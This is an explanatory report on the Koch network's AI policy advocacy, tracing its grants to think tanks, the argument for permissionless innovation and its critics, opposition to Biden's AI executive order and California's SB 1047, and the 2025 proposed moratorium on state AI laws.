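# The Koch network's AI policy advocacy: permissionless innovation and federal preemption of state laws

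## The Koch network and the principle of permissionless innovation

The Koch network is a group of American advocacy and grant-making organisations funded by the industrialist Charles Koch and several hundred other donors. They have long worked on taxes, energy, schools and criminal justice, and since 2023 they have also campaigned on artificial intelligence. They want companies to be free to build and release AI systems without prior government approval. They also want Congress to stop the states from regulating AI themselves, an approach known as federal preemption. They opposed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California bill on the most capable models. In 2025 they backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected.

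These positions rest on permissionless innovation, a principle older than the present AI boom. It holds that the law should allow new technologies by default and intervene only when someone has demonstrated harm. Its best-known advocate wrote the standard book on it at a university research centre that Koch helped to found. People who worked in Koch organisations have since taken the idea to groups that receive little Koch money, or none that is documented. The label "Koch-funded", which journalists attach to nearly everyone on this side of the debate, is therefore accurate for only some of these groups.

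### The network's own groups

Stand Together, called the Seminar Network until 2019, is the Koch network's umbrella organization. AllSides' *The Koch network is reorganizing under a new name and with new priorities* (2019) reported that its donors were around 700 conservatives and libertarians who each gave at least $100,000 a year. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Americans for Prosperity (AFP) and the Koch foundations among the organizations Stand Together funds.

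AFP is the part of the network that meets with legislators. US tax law treats it as a social welfare organisation, free to lobby and to take part in elections. Its sister charity, the AFP Foundation, focuses on research and education and may lobby only within limits. According to Truthdig's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, a report by the climate news site DeSmog, AFP spent more than $157 million to sway voters in 2024. Two smaller groups, the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, work with Hispanic Americans and former soldiers respectively. LittleSis' *Freedom Partners Shared Services*, an entry in a database of political and business ties, describes both as Koch-backed.

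Most of the money for think tanks takes another route, through Stand Together Trust. The Trust announced that it had taken over the Charles Koch Institute's grant-making on January 1st, and that the Institute's training programmes would go to a body named Stand Together Fellowships. Although the Trust is often described as the renamed Institute, the corporation that had been the Institute became the Fellowships in 2022, according to LittleSis. The Trust files its taxes as The Seminar Network, Inc.

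Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $152.8 million in contributions. About three-quarters came from two sister organisations in the Koch network, the Charles Koch Charitable Fund ($63 million) and Stand Together Foundation ($50 million). The Trust paid out $132.5 million in grants that year. ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*, which compiles the yearly returns, shows total spending rising from $45.6 million in 2019 to $158.7 million in 2024. Charles Koch sat on the board until 2021. His son Chase is still a director, and so is Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together and earlier helped run the Mercatus Center, the research centre behind the book on permissionless innovation.

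In 2024 the Trust also invested $4.5 million in a partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund, of which it owned 99.8%. Its share was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year, about 2% of the Trust's total assets of $304 million. Koch's commercial interest in AI is mainly outside the charities, in Koch Inc., which uses AI across its industrial business and has begun to build data centres.

### What the grantees receive

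The Trust's 2024 grant schedule lists 222 recipients. Most have nothing to do with technology, but several work on AI policy. The table compares what Koch foundations gave those groups with the best available measure of their size or other income. Figures for the Charles Koch Foundation, a separate grant-maker, come from its *2024 Form 990PF Public Disclosure Copy* (2025). Revenue figures for the Abundance Institute come from Civic Intelligence, and those for R Street come from Impala's *R Street Institute*. Both services republish tax data.

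| Grantee | Koch foundation grants, 2024 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 from the Trust | Total revenue of $7,096,663 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 from the Trust, $500,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation | The Charles Koch Foundation also gave $2,500,000 to Utah State University, where the centre has its address |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 from the Trust | Total revenue of about $15.1 million |
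| Mercatus Center | $71,730 from the Trust | $24.6 million from George Mason University Foundation, to which the Charles Koch Foundation gave $23.7 million |
| Foundation for American Innovation | No line in the Trust's schedule | Truthdig names the Trust among its supporters, without a sum |

The Abundance Institute, a young think tank in Utah, is Koch-funded. The Trust's grant equals about four-fifths of the institute's revenue for the year and was one of the largest the Trust made. The institute probably could not have operated at anything like that scale without the grant.

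R Street, by contrast, gets little of its money from the Koch network, so calling its AI positions Koch-funded would be misleading. The Trust's grant equals about 1.4% of R Street's 2024 revenue. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* records a single award of $1.25 million in March 2024, for general support over two years. Hewlett is a Californian foundation outside the Koch network. The gap is wider over a longer period. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a profile that a grant-search company built from tax filings, lists $7.1 million from Hewlett between 2020 and 2024 and $935,000 from the Charles Koch Institute between 2020 and 2022. The profile omits the Trust's 2024 grant, but even with that added, Hewlett gave about six times as much. R Street's other large supporters include the Knight Foundation and several funders of clean energy work.

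Mercatus, at George Mason University in Virginia, is the hardest case. A reader who looked only at the Trust's schedule would find $71,730 and conclude that Koch had lost interest. But InfluenceWatch's *Charles G Koch Charitable Foundation* names Mercatus among the organisations that Koch helped to found and that his foundation regularly supports, and the larger sums seem to travel through the university's own fundraising arm. The Charles Koch Foundation gave George Mason University Foundation $23,675,637 in 2024. In the same year, according to Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, that foundation gave Mercatus $24,613,914. The two amounts are close enough to suggest that Koch money makes up much of the Mercatus budget, but the university foundation has other donors and other causes, and the filings do not trace dollars through it. (Grantable lists the 2024 payment twice, so its four-year total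 of $210.9 million from this source is probably about double the true one.)

Mercatus has also received money from unexpected sources. SEJ's *How a ‘Pro-Climate’ Charity Channelled Cash to a Koch-Funded Think Tank* describes an £830,000 gift that passed through Founders Pledge, a London charity. Grantable lists $183,868 in 2021 from Effective Ventures, an umbrella body of the effective altruism movement. Many AI safety advocates come from that movement.

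A grant from the Trust also doesn't reliably show what the recipient thinks about AI. In 2024 the Trust gave $400,000 to the RAND Corporation, whose researchers study catastrophic risks from AI, and $220,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has opposed preemption of state AI laws. Both grants were larger than R Street's. The Trust's award letters forbid recipients to spend the money on lobbying or politics. That rule formally separates the grantees from AFP, which lobbies in its own name, but the separation is weaker than it seems because a general grant that covers rent frees the recipient's other money for other uses.

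### People who moved between the groups

Staff moves link these organisations more closely than grants do. Adam Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation* at Mercatus and left in 2022 for R Street, a think tank with little Koch funding, where he now makes the same argument to Congress. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, worked on technology policy at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together before becoming head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Christopher Koopman worked on technology at Mercatus and then led the Center for Growth and Opportunity before co-founding the Abundance Institute. Truthdig reports that Dean Ball was a fellow at Mercatus, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan at the White House, and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation.

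James Czerniawski has worked for both the network and one of its allies. As an AFP analyst, he co-wrote the group's March 2025 comments to the federal office preparing the Action Plan. The comments complained of more than 800 state AI proposals and urged government to concentrate on "keeping itself out of the way to drive innovation". He later moved to the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group that does not appear in the Trust's 2024 schedule and so, judged by funding, is only an ally. His arguments did not noticeably change after the move.

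A group's absence from one foundation's grant list for one year is weak evidence that it received no Koch money. The Trust gave $2.7 million to National Philanthropic Trust, which manages accounts from which donors recommend gifts, and the Trust's schedule doesn't show where that money went next. Still, unless a filing shows Koch funding, a group is best described as an ally rather than a grantee. Companies such as Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have their own reasons to want light regulation and ample money to argue for it.

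### The argument for permission by default

The network's view originated outside AI policy. Stand Together Trust presents Charles Koch as a businessman who concluded that "a top-down, one-size-fits-all approach" stifles innovation, and in 2022 the Trust named its newsletter on schools *Permissionless Education*. Thierer's book, which Mercatus published in 2014 and expanded in 2016, applied the same idea to technology in detail.

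Permissionless innovation addresses what Thierer calls "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. It holds that they should not have to, unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm. This allows for restrictions but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants one, whereas a licensing system would require the inventor to show that the product is safe.

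Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which holds that society should restrict a technology that may do serious harm until its makers show it is safe enough. His main objection to that principle comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer through trial and error. People learn what goes wrong with a machine by using it, so a rule that permits no trial without a prior guarantee against error prevents that learning. Thierer adds that anyone can imagine a worst case for anything, so a policy based on worst cases forbids a great deal that would have turned out well, and nobody sees the loss because the forbidden products never exist. People also adapt to new technologies, as they did when the portable camera caused a panic about privacy in the 1890s and manners and law then adjusted.

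The criticism applies to the strong form of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. A government can follow this version and still allow most inventions.

Thierer cites the internet as proof that permission by default works. The US government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and in 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead". No one needed a licence to start a search engine or an online shop. American firms came to dominate the industry, while Europe, which had stricter rules on data, produced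 few companies of comparable size. But the United States also had deeper capital markets, a single language and decades of public spending on computer science, and the book's comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of policy.

The last step is to address harm after it occurs, which Thierer would do through suits for negligence or defective products, contract law, fraud prosecutions, and action by consumer protection agencies. Under this approach, a lender who uses software to discriminate breaks the same law as a lender who does it by hand. The law governs how AI is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model owes no special duty before release.

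### When remedies come too late

Advocates of AI safety object that some harms leave nobody to compensate or nobody able to pay. Steven Shavell, comparing liability with safety regulation in 1984, observed that the threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful only up to the value of what it could lose. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can spend $200 million to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution would prevent an expected loss to society of $1 billion, five times its cost. But the firm can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by doing nothing. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the firm's expected loss would fall to $25 million. This can happen even if the firm acts in good faith, and raising damages does not change the result once the firm is bankrupt.

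Markus Anderljung and colleagues applied the case to AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They argue that such models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that a model can spread through theft or open publication until no one can recall it. If they are right, the learning that Wildavsky valued may come from the accident itself. The paper therefore proposes safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for the few developers at the frontier.

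Defenders of permissionless innovation first answer that existing law already covers AI. Regulators on the other side of the debate have said the same. In April 2023, when the Biden administration's civil rights and consumer agencies announced that they would police automated systems under existing statutes, Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The answer is strong for discrimination, fraud and faulty products, although victims may struggle to prove how an opaque system caused their loss. It does not solve Shavell's problem, because existing law cannot make a company pay more than it has.

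The principle of permissionless innovation supports federal preemption only if Congress leaves general state law in force. Those who oppose rules before release because courts can act afterwards rely on legal remedies for negligence, defective products and consumer fraud, and in the United States much of that law is state law.

Their other reply is that delay also kills people. Drug regulation supplies evidence for both sides. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the flow of new drugs onto the American market fell by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Some patients must have died waiting for medicines that worked. But the same system of approval before sale had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the American market. Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone cannot settle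 the argument for precaution. The safety advocates' cases differ in scale and in the chance that one failure would strike everywhere at once and leave no one able to correct it.

Thierer's rule makes an exception when there is a compelling case of serious harm. The dispute is over what counts as compelling before the harm occurs. Thierer and his allies regard most catastrophic scenarios as speculation and fear that a regulator with power to stop a product will use it on ordinary products. Safety advocates reply that requiring demonstrated harm means waiting for the disaster when it has no precedent. One intermediate position comes from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse, so that firms would pay for the larger risk while they still could. This would keep enforcement after the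 fact and partly correct its weakness in dealing with catastrophic risk, provided the smaller accidents come first.

### How far the internet precedent reaches

The internet policy of the 1990s is a less exact model for AI policy than it appears. Under permissionless innovation, developers are free to release products without prior approval but are accountable for harm afterwards. Section 230 removed much of that accountability by barring most suits against websites over their users' content and overriding conflicting state laws. Because Congress had ruled out enforcement for a large class of harms, the internet's success provides little evidence about whether after-the-fact enforcement can control a powerful technology. People who blame social media for harm to teenagers cite the same history as a warning. Congress also set some rules in advance. In 1998 it required websites to get parents'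 consent before collecting data from young children.

The harms also differ, though much of today's AI resembles the websites of 1997. A bad website hurt its visitors, and its owner could take it down. A tutoring program or an invoice-sorting tool can likewise fail in public, lose its customers and improve, and a licence requirement would mostly keep small firms out. The precedent and Thierer's warning about unseen benefits both apply well to such products.

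Permissionless innovation carries over badly to frontier models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Frontier developers are also far from being garage start-ups, because training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can attempt it. A safety duty confined to those companies would leave nearly every other innovator as free as before. The principle's defenders doubt that the duty would stay confined to them. They expect that as computing gets cheaper, thresholds that now cover only the largest companies will come to cover ordinary ones.

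## Opposition to Biden's AI order and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad plan for managing the risks of AI, on October 30, 2023. Americans for Prosperity objected the same day. In the group's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023), technology analyst James Czerniawski accused the White House of "hostility toward emerging technology" and of copying Europe. He approved of one part, which aimed to bring more high-skilled workers into the country.

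Much of the order instructed federal agencies. Over the next year the AFP Foundation concentrated on section 4.2, which put duties on private companies.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to describe their training runs, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners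 of the largest computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

Section 4.2 required companies to file reports but gave the department no power to forbid a training run or a release, so it did not create the kind of permission requirement that permissionless innovation rules out. AFP still opposed it, objecting mainly to the authority the president had relied on.

Biden based the AI order's reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could steer industry towards defence needs. Section 705 lets the president require reports from any person when they are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. Earlier administrations had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. Biden used it to demand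 continuing reports, even from firms with no government contract.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called Biden's AI order an abuse of emergency power. "AI is here to stay. It is a reality, not an emergency," it wrote in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023). Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the Foundation, argued that only Congress could regulate AI, and that calling it an emergency would give the president economic powers for a crisis that would never end.

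### Records requests, a lawsuit and a comment

On November 14, 2023, the Foundation sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Commerce Department and its National Institute of Standards and Technology. It asked for records on the legal authority for section 4.2 and the founding of the US AI Safety Institute. It also asked for officials' emails that mentioned AI along with keywords such as "Obama" and "Center for Humane Technology", a non-profit critical of the technology industry. The keywords suggest that the Foundation wanted to know who outside the administration had influenced the order.

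Neither agency produced the records by its deadline in December, and the Foundation sued. In a complaint dated January 10, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the judge to make the two agencies process its requests, hand over the documents and pay its legal costs. It announced the case on January 26 in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). Despite that title, the suit did not challenge the order, and a win would have left every reporting duty in place.

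The Foundation's objection to the AI order was part of a broader campaign against emergency powers, and it put this wider case to a House subcommittee in March. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) treated the order as the latest in a series of misuses of the Act that also included baby formula, solar panel parts and heat pumps. They wanted Congress to restrict the Act to defence and to end any presidential determination under it after 30 days unless Congress approved. Without significant reform, they wrote, Congress should consider letting the Act expire in 2025.

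In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company planning a training run above 10^26 operations to notify the department each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all well resourced, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

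On October 7, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) urged the department to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the department's estimate of the burden, which was small compared with what such companies spend on a single model. The burden could have grown, however, because the rule had no end date and let the department ask about matters beyond the listed topics. The concern about trade secrets also had some force, because a file on every leading developer's security arrangements would have been worth stealing, even though the Act protects the confidentiality of such reports.

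Business groups and AI companies asked for less than the Foundation did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Anthropic wanted them twice a year, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the department could collect and how it could use the answers. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself. In contrast, Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, for broader reports and a confidential channel for employees. The Foundation's position on this rule therefore can't be explained as repeating what the regulated companies wanted.

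Americans for Prosperity also opposed new rules on AI in political advertising, in testimony to the Senate in May 2024 and in comments to the Federal Communications Commission that September. It argued that AI could especially help smaller campaigns with limited resources.

### The dispute over the president's authority

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, treated the Foundation's comment as typical of the legal criticism and judged that criticism unsound. Congress has several times widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well beyond weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The Act does not limit section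 705 surveys to a single occasion.

The Foundation's slogan also did not fit the provision it was attacking. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the Act refers to meeting defence needs in peacetime as well as in war. The order did use emergency powers in its directions on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but those relied on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015.

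Mercatus, the Koch-supported research centre, offered a more careful version of the argument. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, pointed out that section 705 allows reports only for administering the Act, whose purpose is to secure supplies needed for national defence. AI was not in short supply, so a court might demand a closer link between the reports and that purpose. It might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political significance.

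Mehra's argument is weaker on the order's purpose. The brief draws on passages about discrimination, labelling and displaced workers from the order's opening statements of purpose, but section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, courts could have upheld much of section 4.2 with a narrower justification.

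The Foundation made a stronger argument when it said that Congress should decide whether a new industry must report to the government indefinitely. Bullock, who defended the rule, would also have preferred a statute. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule never took effect, so the courts never had to rule on the question.

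### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that went well beyond reporting requirements, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the federal order's threshold, but only if the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, by training it further on new data, took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

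SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

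A hypothetical developer plans a model that will use 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million in computing. Its tests later show that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water system. The table compares the developer's duties under the bill with its position if the only constraint were after-the-fact enforcement.

| Stage | Under SB 1047 | Under after-the-fact enforcement alone |
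|---|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that includes tests for critical harm | No specific duty |
| After the worrying test | Keep the model off the market while it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer decides, knowing that a careless release may count against it in court |
| Each year of operation | Hire an outside auditor and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance | No specific duty |
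| If someone steals the weights | Report the theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours | No duty specific to AI |
| After an attack | The Attorney General may seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, here $15 million, for a first violation; victims may still sue for negligence | Victims may sue for negligence, and must prove that the developer's carelessness caused their loss |

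The required level of care would have been much the same in both columns. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early draft, noted that California already makes people liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", and the final bill likewise required developers to take "reasonable care". Under the bill, though, a developer would have had to act on the test result before anyone was hurt, and a court could have judged it by its protocol and audits. The duty to hold back a dangerous model mattered more than the penalty, which alone would have done little about the problem that Shavell identified, since $15 million is trivial compared with a disaster costing billions.

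### Who opposed the bill

ALEC Action is the lobbying affiliate of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills with conservative state legislators. On June 14, 2024, it and representatives of eight other organisations wrote to the California legislature, warning that developers might face criminal and civil liability for abuse by bad actors and that SB 1047 would discourage open-source models (ALEC Action, 2024). The warning about criminal liability was exaggerated, because drafts of the bill made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so the crime would have been lying to the state.

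R Street joined seven other groups in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 27, the day before the bill passed the Assembly. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) lists the others, including the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress and two Bay Area business associations. Neither R Street nor ALEC Action is one of the Koch network's own groups, and R Street gets a very small share of its income from the Trust.

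AFP welcomed the veto of SB 1047, but the public evidence does not show that it campaigned for one. Its California chapter may have lobbied privately. The AI statements on AFP's website from October 2023 to November 2024 deal with the federal order, the Defense Production Act and elections, and none is about the California bill. AFP stated a clear position six months after the veto, when Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025) called SB 1047 "an extraordinarily bad proposal" that would "create a massive bureaucracy" and credited Newsom with stopping it.

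### Development or misuse

The coalition objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and it wanted legislation that held bad actors directly responsible. It quoted eight members of Congress from California, who argued that it was unreasonable to require developers to fully control their customers' behaviour.

SB 1047 regulated AI development but did not require developers to have complete control over their models. A developer that took reasonable care would have met the standard even if a criminal later bypassed its safeguards. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, not every copy of an open model.

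Punishing people who misuse AI works for deepfakes, ALEC Action's example, because a prosecutor can find the culprit and the law can scale the penalty to the harm. It works poorly against a terrorist who expects to die. If a model acting with little human oversight causes a disaster, there may be no misuser to punish, which leaves only the developer's ordinary liability, with the limits Shavell described.

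The objection is stronger when it concerns what developers can know. The same skill in finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws, and a developer must write its protocol before it knows what the model will be able to do. "Unreasonable risk" gives little guidance when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. The law firm Pillsbury noted that a late version of SB 1047 applied to all large models regardless of their potential for harm. The developer of a harmless model would still have had to pay for the protocol and the audits.

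The signers also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research that found language models could not learn independently and so posed no existential threat. That finding, even if correct, does not rule out someone using a model to help build a weapon. No one had yet caused mass casualties with a general-purpose model, but safety advocates wanted the law in place before someone did.

Another complaint was that a state agency could redefine which models the bill covered. Starting in 2027, the agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million condition was set in the statute and would have risen with inflation. This partly answers the fear that cheaper computing would gradually bring small firms under the rules. The signers also feared that nobody could calculate the "average market price" of cloud computing, since large customers negotiate their own terms.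 The bill left that calculation to the developer, provided it was reasonable.

### The sponsors' replies and the amendments

Wiener described the bill as a "commonsense measure". According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he said it would write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made. If the companies were keeping those commitments, the added cost would be modest. But they were free to abandon a voluntary commitment when a test gave an unwelcome result or a competitor was about to release first, and the bill would have removed that freedom. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the law, while opponents objected to losing flexibility in a field that changes every few months.

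Wiener also made concessions. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that legislators removed a proposed Frontier Model Division with power to charge fees, and replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a statement to the Attorney General. They also narrowed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, by changing "can" cause such harm to "will" cause it. But they moved the first annual audits up from 2028 to 2026, which did not help developers. The bill that Newsom received kept a Board of Frontier Models, but AFP's later phrase about a massive bureaucracy fits the earlier drafts better.

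The coalition accepted that the sponsors had made these changes in good faith but said the changes did not fix the basic problem. This was consistent with its objection to any duties on AI development, which no amendment could have satisfied.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he expressed concern for California's AI industry and, like the coalition, favored looking at how people use a system. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them, and that it didn't consider whether a model operated in a high-risk setting.

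Newsom disagreed with the coalition on the central question of catastrophic harm. The coalition had dismissed such harms as theoretical, but he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also faulted the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous and the public might feel falsely secure. AFP praised the veto without mentioning this part of his reasoning, which is an argument for regulating more models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

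There is little sign that the Koch network's grantees or allies changed the outcome. Newsom had publicly warned against overregulating AI before ALEC Action sent its letter in June, as the group noted. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all objected to the bill. So had Nancy Pelosi and the eight House members whom the coalition quoted, all fellow Democrats to whom Newsom had more reason to listen than to R Street. His decision is easy to explain without the coalition, though it may have helped to show that opposition crossed party lines.

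Some of those Democrats had objected to this bill but not to every rule for AI developers. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, reminded them that they had endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections. The group asked them to pass such protections in Congress.

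## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2024 to July 2025

On May 29, 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, the R Street Institute published Adam Thierer's *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium*. Thierer proposed that Congress stop all bills like SB 1047 by suspending new AI regulation while lawmakers worked out which problems needed it. The moratorium would have applied to the federal government as well as the states. It would have ruled out a new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and overridden state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Thierer wanted to leave some matters to the states, including parts of education, insurance and law enforcement, and did not say how long the moratorium should last. He presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following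 week (Thierer, 2024).

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) took up the idea of a moratorium in March 2025, when its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked the White House to act as "convener and teacher, driving a moratorium to establish a learning period". AFP said the period was for Congress and federal regulators to learn, but its main complaint was about state bills, and its model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restrains states. It proposed no text or end date for the moratorium. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, so AFP's request is weak evidence that the Koch network brought the moratorium about.

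R Street was closer to the people who wrote the bill. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), addressed to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 3, presented the moratorium as a second-best option. Thierer preferred that Congress preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain, and a moratorium did not require them to. He wrote that the moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models.

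The committee's chairman published a moratorium on May 11, and Thierer endorsed it in testimony ten days later. Thierer told an interviewer that he had floated the idea but had written none of the language Congress was considering, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The moratorium's text supports his account, since it left federal agencies free to regulate and took more power from the states than he had proposed.

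### What the House text prohibited

The moratorium was part of section 43201 of *HR 1*, the Republican budget bill, which also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computers. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

For ten years from enactment, no state or local government could "enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The word "enforce" meant the ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough that it would probably include an ordinary credit score. It covered any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially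 influence or replace human decision making".

The first exception protected a state law that met these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement so as to help people adopt it.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, a documentation duty or civil liability, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
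- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The bill joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. A general consumer protection statute would fail, because no legislature passed it to help AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025) treated the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. This reading makes better sense of the bill, since the literal one gives the words about general laws almost no effect. A court might also have held that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI. But states would have had to rely on judges to adopt one of these readings.

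Another exception, which Frazier and Thierer left out of their list, exempted any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have jailed someone for making a deepfake, but could not have enforced a new AI-specific right for the victim to sue. The deregulatory bill would have given legislators a reason to attach criminal penalties to AI rules they wanted to keep.

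### The Senate versions and the vote

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, and a plain ban on state laws looked at risk of exclusion. On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the ban to federal funding. States would have to pause their AI rules to qualify for a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, which the bill added to the federal broadband programme, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The pause would still last ten years. Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that Cruz had also dropped the exception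 for criminal penalties. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted the provision after its sponsors renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).

Cruz called the scheme voluntary because states could turn down the new $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that one clause would freeze the entire $42.45 billion broadband programme until states certified their compliance, even if they took none of the new money. On that reading, Utah alone could have lost its $317 million allocation. Cruz revised the text in late June, but Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still argued that states could lose all their broadband funding.

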